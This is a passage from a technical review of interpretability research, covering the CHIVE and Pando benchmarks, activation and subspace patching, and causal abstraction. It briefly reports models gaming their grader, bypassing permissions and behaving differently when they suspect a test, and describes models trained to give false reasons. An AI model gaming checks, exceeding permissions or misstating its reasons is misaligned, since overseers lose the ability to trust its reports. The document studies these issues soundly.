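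| Add a comment explaining what the arguments do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The results support the agent's explanation and rule out confusion caused by the rest of the script. But the agent also listed "avoiding calling out a bug to stay helpful" as refuted, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictors only against the measured effects of the edits.

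They turned each investigation into as many as four claims that a specific edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was 15 or less. They left out claims with changes in between, such as the 44-point effect of asking for bugs. With 30 responses per condition, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds reduces the number of labels that chance could decide.

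The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each edit was worth trying. The team also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur when the experiment was repeated. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Predictions with and without the tools

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. In the transcript-only baseline, it read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In each of the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. With the activation oracle, it could query any stretch of the conversation. With the NLA or SAE tool, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and receive either the NLA's descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features at each token.

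The predictor was not allowed to edit the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This excluded activation patching and steering.

The table gives the AUROC for each predictor on the Gemma claims. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking.

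| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. When the team varied the number of tool calls and tokens available to Opus, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

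A large benefit is unlikely, but these intervals don't rule out a very small one. In a different comparison on a similar number of claims, the paper gives an interval from −0.021 to +0.020, so the experiment could probably have missed an improvement of 0.01. The tools also failed to help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with the 4,433 Gemma claims the team had before filtering. An AI agent spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

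### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output did affect Opus's predictions. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In more than 80% of these changes, it switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In the coding example, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Karvonen and colleagues report that this helped the predictor recognise that the names were misleading. However, the description includes only the names and the mistaken range, so the predictor had to infer that the names had caused the mistake.

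The tools' output almost always covered both the cue in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. A language model checked the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the causal link between them in only three cases. Weaker hints of the link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

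Sometimes a plausible description pointed to the wrong cause. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that setting, Gemma stopped using the name.

The NLA's descriptions of the activations at "xqc" were about examples of famous streamers. They may have been accurate, since xqc is a famous streamer, but they made the predictor less confident that the default setting mattered, and its estimate for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32. The example illustrates Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does.

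The same kinds of tools had done better on models with secrets. When an activation oracle detected the secret word "moon", the word stood out because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. The causes in CHIVE are ordinary parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out.

### Guessing the cause from the behaviour

Interpretability tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA this way, including the one where Claude replied in Russian to an English prompt. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, for their five best explanations. Both models' training data ended before the NLA study came out.

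In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least six of ten attempts. Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty training data behind the Russian replies in all ten. The test may somewhat overstate how well guessing works, because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. Even so, the NLA wasn't needed to come up with these explanations.

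The team also tested whether a model can use its own internal states to predict its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how prompt edits affected Qwen, then did the same with examples about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both had apparently learned from the examples, and there was no sign that either used privileged information about itself.

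The team trained models to explain their own behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, which predicted better from the transcript alone. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

### Behaviours that are harder to test

Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades its work. Such behaviour may have clearer internal representations, which would make the tools more useful.

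The system cards also often include claims about what a model represented or believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Detecting such a belief could be valuable even if it doesn't help predict the effects of a prompt edit. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Their results give little reason to trust the tools on counterfactual claims like this one.

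Most of these case studies have no transcript-only baseline, so it is hard to know how much the tools contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend distinguishing what only the tools revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript. They would treat causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases that can be checked.

CHIVE also favours methods that study only inputs and outputs, because all its correct answers come from editing prompts. One of the paper's authors makes this point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, and expects internal evidence to matter more when researchers can't make a suitable edit. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone because it suspects a test, and researchers would find it hard to write a realistic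 test that gives the model a chance to do such harm.

The same author had still thought that the tools might help in CHIVE, because some causes are hard to see in the transcript. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that revealed the effect of the show's position would have helped here.

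### Models with known rules

Researchers have to infer the causes of CHIVE's behaviours from experiments, so they may miss some. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 models to follow rules they had chosen themselves. Each model is a version of Gemma-2-2B that reads ten pieces of information, called fields, and answers a yes-or-no question about buying a car, watching a film or violating a safety policy.

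Each rule is a decision tree, a series of conditions that leads to an answer, and uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answer, a third to answer without a reason, and a third to give a false reason based on entirely different fields.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a request that leads to the answer "yes". The true rule and the false account each use three fields:

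| True rule | False account |
|---|---|
| Oversight is low | The user is unauthorised |
| Logging is off | The request's complexity is above 80 (it is 85) |
| Estimated risk is above 70 (it is 90) | The user's trust score is below 50 (it is 22) |

This request meets all six conditions, and the false account gives sensible reasons for suspicion, so a reader couldn't tell from this one answer that the account is false. Testing the same request with an authorised user would help, because the false account suggests that the answer might change, while under the true rule it would stay "yes".

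When a model gives true reasons for its behaviour, a researcher can learn the rule it follows just by asking, without internal evidence. A tool that reveals the same rule may then seem more useful than it is. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they compare each tool with predictors given the same examples, with or without the model's stated reason.

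### How much internal evidence could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. Let D be the examples of the model's answers, V its stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets and the new input, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

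The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the stated reason and the new input.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right-hand inequality, let q be the probability of "yes" without the tool and q_W the probability with it. The best predictor picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. The tool therefore improves accuracy by at most the average size of the change from q to q_W. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average to the square root above.

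If the tool provides no new information about the answer, I is zero and the best possible accuracy stays the same. But a small amount of information can allow a noticeable improvement. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, which is less than 1% of the about 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no answer with even odds.

The limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor might miss a pattern in the examples and then notice it with the help of a tool that adds no new information. Better predictions in an experiment therefore don't prove that the tool revealed anything missing from the examples.

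### What helped in Pando

For each model, the predictor received ten inputs with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule based on the examples and any additional evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the new inputs.

The additional evidence came from one source at a time. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is to each input word. Relevance patching (RelP), a related method, uses modified rules to trace importance backwards through the network. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the features that connect the input to the answer. The table gives accuracy for the three groups of models, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

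| Evidence besides the ten examples | Models trained to give no reason | Models trained to give the true reason | Models trained to give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
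| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reason worked best when the model was truthful, but when the model gave false reasons, asking was slightly worse than using the examples alone. RelP helped in all three groups, while SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly.

RelP's advantage was larger when there were fewer examples. With only three, the advantage was about 10 points for models that gave no reason or a false one. For models that gave no reason, it fell from 6.5 points when the rule had two fields to 3.6 for more complex rules with four, partly because the predictor still had to find the right thresholds.

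The improvement looks smaller against another baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and predicts the answer that most of them give. The program has no access to the model's internals, but its design relies on knowing in advance that the rule is a decision tree. For models that gave no reason, it scored 77.1%, almost halfway from the score of GPT-5.1 with examples alone to RelP's score. For models that gave false reasons, it scored 78.5%, about the same as RelP.

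However, RelP did provide some information about the rules. The team also measured how well the predictors identified the fields in each rule, using F1, which penalises both missing and incorrect fields. For models that gave no reason, the score was 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% for the decision-tree program and 61.6% with examples alone.

### Describing the input and explaining the decision

To see why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that different methods gave fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores for RelP but only about 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. The SAE scores were no better than chance at distinguishing fields in the rule from other fields.

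One model, for example, answered "yes" whenever the car was a used one. The active SAE features included some about the car's condition and others about BMW and vehicle safety. These features accurately describe the input, but none shows which fact determined the answer. RelP ranked the car's condition first with a score of 7.85, not far above the 6.82 for price, which had no effect on the answer.

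The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs and circuit tracing, because the researchers used versions made for the original Gemma without adapting them to the new models. It may also be too favourable to gradient methods, since each field corresponds to particular words in the input. In a recap of *Pando*, one author therefore trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. While adjusting the prompts, the same author several times thought a tool was working, then found that the result was not statistically significant or that they had focused on the encouraging parts of the output.

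The two studies cover several widely used tools, and most gave no measurable advantage over predictors without internal evidence. SAE features did not help in either study, though the studies used different models and very different tasks. Only gradient methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points in most comparisons, and part of that gain could have come from better use of the examples.

Both teams also explained the failures similarly. The unsuccessful tools mostly showed what the model was representing, but the predictors needed to know what would change its answer. A gradient comes closer to providing that information, because it estimates how a small change in the input would affect the answer.

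Karvonen and colleagues do not know whether activations lack the necessary causal information or whether current tools fail to extract it. RelP's success in Pando doesn't answer this question, because RelP also uses the weights that connect the activations to the answer. Testing gradient methods on CHIVE's claims would show whether these methods can also help with ordinary conversations, where the cause of a model's behaviour may be the order of a list or the meaning of a phrase.

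## Patching a direction that the model does not use

Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors edit activations, but such edits are the usual way to get causal evidence in other research. However, if researchers search for an edit that produces the effect they expect, they may find one that works through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### Replacing one direction of an activation

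Activation patching usually replaces everything a component computes at one position. If a concept occupies only one direction in the activation, a more precise experiment is possible. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, or a few directions, and leaves the rest alone. For a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

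h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

where h is the activation in the current run and h_source is the activation from a run on another input. The dot product measures how far the two differ along v. After the patch, h′ matches the source along v and the original in every perpendicular direction.

Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about something the model keeps track of, such as which of two names came first. The hypothesis predicts how the model's answer should change if that information came from the source input. Training then adjusts v, but not the model, until the patched model gives the predicted answer. In the version that *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes, training minimises

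−Σ log p(y_source | patched run)

where y_source is the correct next token for the source input. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

Patching a component chosen beforehand may well have no effect. DAS searches a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions for a direction that has the effect, so a false hypothesis is more likely to pass.

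### A network with three hidden values

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how the search can go wrong. For an input x, the network computes the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third hidden value carries x to the output.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 3, so that the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third value alone, gives

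(h_source − h) · v = (2, 0, 2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = √2

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 1, 1)

output = 0×2 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 3

| Patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| All three values | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

The misleading patch produces the same output as the correct one. Makelov and colleagues call the first value disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call the second value dormant because it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Patching either value alone leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their combination takes the difference between the two inputs' disconnected values and adds half of it to the dormant value. No input produces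 the resulting state, (2, 1, 1), without an intervention, but this cannot be seen from the output.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, mainly send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The team used DAS to look for this signal at the final word, in the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. Both lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP.

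Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should push the model towards the repeated name. The team measured this by how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)

A reduction above 100% means the model now scores the repeated name above the correct one on average. A negative reduction means the patch strengthened the correct answer.

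| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

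Patching the DAS direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference. But patching the whole MLP, which transfers everything the MLP computes about the order of the names, slightly helps the correct answer. The MLP converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 output numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space are disconnected from its output. When the team removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of its effect disappeared.

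As a control, the team made an MLP with random weights, trained a DAS direction on its hidden values, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so successful patching at this location does not show that the real MLP had learned anything about them. Testing on new examples would not have exposed the problem, because the original direction had already worked on sentences with new names, places and templates.

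Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. When one component passes a signal to another through the residual stream, every MLP between them also receives the signal, even if it does not use it. The MLP's hidden values then vary with the signal, which provides the disconnected part of the direction. The MLP's output weights can write in any direction of the residual stream, which provides the dormant part.

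It is also possible that the MLP contains two real position signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for a particular layer, but they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

### A direction that passed further tests

The direction in the residual stream is a more successful case. All the information at a position passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component there can send the signal around the patch. The team also tested whether the circuit uses the direction. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers' queries can't read made little difference. The team then calculated from the name movers which direction would most strongly shift these heads' attention between the two names. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about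 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to the DAS direction, as expected from the published account.

A direction that merely activated a dormant pathway would have been unlikely to pass these tests. But the tests were possible only because earlier experiments had identified the heads that send and receive the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking its results against more than the model's final answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows their advice about the residual stream. It looks for subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than for the largest patching effect.

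### Editing a stored fact

Makelov and colleagues extended the argument to factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. They found directions in its MLPs that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

They then linked these patches to ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. ROME changes an MLP's output weights from W to

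W′ = W + abᵀ

ROME's weight edit adds the vector a to the MLP's output, scaled by how strongly the hidden values match the pattern b. Similarly, a patch along v adds the vector Wv, scaled by the difference between the two runs' hidden values along v. The team proved that every such patch in an MLP has a matching weight edit with the same effect on that MLP's output at the patched word. They also closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a slightly more general kind of patch. These approximations had almost no effect once the team removed their disconnected parts.

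An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which may be why edits sometimes work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. ROME is meant to change the model, so this isn't a fault in the method. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues call a direction illusory if it loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Wu and colleagues argue that even a good explanation can meet this definition.

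They apply this definition to the third hidden value of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. The output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore the direction (1, 0, 0), but they also ignore (0, −1, 2), because 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0. The correct direction therefore has a disconnected part too:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Patching with only the last vector raises the output from 1 to 1.4. This increase is one fifth of the original effect, so the correct direction would count as illusory.

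The one-fifth figure depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 3, although Wu and colleagues expected this to make the problem worse. The misleading direction also gives 3 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction and the treatment reduces both patches to it. So Wu and colleagues' broader point holds for this network, where removing the disconnected part can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions of its hidden values.

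Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs can change activations in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation need not avoid those directions. They agree that the patterns Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, but consider them facts about the geometry of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Rotating the coordinates of the tiny network's hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of the correct one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with the residual stream that bypasses it. They object to this mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

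In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task where GPT-2 small is right 91.6% of the time, and they would call this a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate a tiny effect. For example, if the correct answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves.

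In the IOI experiment, the average logit difference was about 3.3, which means odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the correct name. Patching the MLP direction reduced that difference by 46.7%, leaving odds of about 6 to 1. The patch therefore had a substantial effect on the model's confidence, even though it rarely changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads contribute to the answer in this circuit, so patching a single component would seldom change it. But a researcher who measured only accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction.

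Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS was 70% accurate in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% accurate in the MLP. They traced the position signal mostly to the attention heads in that layer. The two teams therefore agree on where the signal is, and much of their dispute is about what to call a patch that works elsewhere.

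The answer depends on which claim the patch is meant to support. The MLP direction can change the model's output, so a claim about control would be true. The mechanistic claim, that GPT-2 small uses this direction to keep track of the names, is much less likely to be true. Patching the whole MLP did not have the expected effect, and a random MLP worked even better. Neither result depends on the disputed definition.

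Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. One of them, Christopher Potts, also co-wrote the reply. They show that DAS and other common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They consider this harmless for many claims if the change has no effect on later layers, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway and the claim is about the model's normal mechanism. They found no general method for telling these cases apart.

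### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created test cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could see how much each patch depended on them.

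One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With three of the four types of planted pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successful patches got most of their effect from that pathway. On a grammar task that required "is" or "are", the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS will therefore often use a hidden pathway if one is available, especially when the model's own signal is harder to exploit. Checking how unusual the patched activation looked did not reveal which patches worked through a planted pathway. In the pronoun task, those patches tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were.

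These experiments can't show how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen patched unmodified models while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer. At most 0.8% of successful patches from the standard methods depended heavily on neurons leaving that range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in that model, about 30% of successful patches on the grammar task depended on neurons leaving the range.

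The low figure is only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of misleading patches when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also missed any route through attention.

### How training inflates the effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why, in published results, patching a direction found by DAS often changes a model's output more than replacing the entire activation (whole-state patching) does, even though the direction is only part of that activation. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it shows how much of the effect the network itself produces at that site, and any additional effect needs another explanation.

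Their explanation starts from an approximation that is exact for the tiny network. Let Δ be h_source − h, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. Then

effect of patching along v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

effect of whole-state patching = w · Δ

If researchers divide the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of the directions add up to the effect of the whole. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

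½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

which occurs when v points halfway between w and Δ. In the tiny network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2). Whole-state patching raises the output by 2, from 1 to the correct value of 3. The halfway direction raises it by ½(2 + √40) ≈ 4.16, to about 5.16. The third hidden value gives the correct answer, but an objective that always rewards a larger effect would prefer the halfway direction. The usual DAS objective has this tendency, because it keeps rewarding confidence in the source answer until the model is almost certain.

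Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 language tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. With the usual objective, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the objective was to match the whole-state effect, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3% of it. Changing the objective removed most of the excess, which is strong evidence that the objective had caused it.

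The size of the excess is also roughly predictable before training. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. On tasks with two possible answers, the angle between the average w and the average Δ over many input pairs was typically about 80 degrees, so the effect could be up to about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then examined six of the smaller models at 18,221 sites, each a combination of a layer and a part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites, about 90%. One task gave the model the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and asked for a verdict on the film. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole activation at "cherished" produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching only the DAS direction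 produced 86%.

Much of the difference came from attention. The patch made the last word attend more to "cherished". When the researchers held all later attention fixed, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. Across all the sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of DAS's excess but only about 10% of the whole-state effect. This may partly explain why Liu and Chen found so few misleading patches in unmodified models, since they checked only MLP neurons.

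At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched one other part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small. Their median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. But a map showing only where DAS has a significant effect would include sites that the network may not use.

The problem also affects comparisons between methods. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. A mistake in the released code had affected scores on 19 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it, several simpler methods came close to whole-state patching, while DAS stayed above it. They conclude that DAS's lead is an excess effect, not evidence that it finds better locations.

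These results support Wu and colleagues' view that training choices matter. But the excess comes from the usual DAS objective, so it is not limited to Makelov and colleagues' experiments. It also often persists on new examples. On IOI sentences with new templates, the DAS effect still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 models tested with two names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect. In the IOI experiment, this comparison casts doubt on the MLP direction, because patching the direction gives 46.7% and patching the whole state gives −8%. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, which can be right for the wrong reason. The misleading direction in the tiny network would pass, because patching it gives exactly the same output as whole-state patching. Makelov and colleagues' successful direction in the residual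 stream would look inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The better evidence for that direction is that the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read from it.

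## Finding a chosen algorithm inside an untrained network

DAS is one form of a broader test called causal abstraction. A researcher writes an algorithm that could solve a task, decides which parts of a network might hold each of the algorithm's variables, and swaps the values of those parts between inputs. If the network usually responds as the algorithm would, the researcher concludes that it implements the algorithm. But the result depends on how the researcher translates activations into variables, and a flexible enough translation can make even an untrained network pass.

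### A test with two pairs

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a task with two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. One algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and then compares the two results. In the table, letters stand for the items.

| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
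|---|---|---|---|
| First input: A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Second input: D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| First input, with the left result from the second | no | no | yes |

The correct answer for both inputs is "no", but the algorithm's answer after the swap is "yes". If a network uses this algorithm, replacing its stored result for the left pair should also change its answer to "yes". The test looks demanding because the network must give an answer that is wrong for both original inputs.

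To find the stored result, the researcher trains an alignment map φ. The map turns an activation vector h into a new list of numbers of the same length, and some of these numbers stand for the variable. The map must be reversible, so that the researcher can swap those numbers and return to an ordinary activation:

z = φ(h), z_source = φ(h_source)

h′ = φ⁻¹(z, with the chosen numbers taken from z_source)

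If φ is a rotation and the researcher swaps only one number, the swap is the same as patching along one direction. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the algorithm's answer.

Such swaps can rule out explanations that ablation does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either place holds a 1. Setting just one of them to zero leaves the output correct, so A alone, B alone and the two together all count as perfectly faithful circuits. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, which an explanation based on B alone would not predict. The same experiment on B rules out A alone.

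### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched to every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has possible activations that would lead to each answer.
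- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The team considers these assumptions reasonable in practice. They also proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose φ produces two numbers, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare. The map gives every input its own code and writes it in both places, so input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). Swapping the first number from input 42 into the run on input 17 gives (42, 17).

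No ordinary run produces the pair (42, 17), so the map can turn it back into any unused activation. The pair identifies both inputs, which determine the algorithm's output. The proof therefore assigns the pair to an unused activation that makes the network produce that output, and does the same for every other mixed pair. There are always enough unused activations because the possible activations vastly outnumber the inputs.

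Without a swap, applying φ and then reversing it returns the original activation, so the map cannot change the network's answer. This is why the theorem requires a network that already solves the task.

The theorem means that an unrestricted test can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers, although researchers wanted to use it for that. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found that several algorithms can match the same network.

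### Results from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, up to reversible neural networks.

They first used small networks with three layers of 16 hidden values. When the maps were rotations, the IIA of the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the two results. With the complex maps, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

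In the best of five runs, the most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything. Random guessing would score about 50%.

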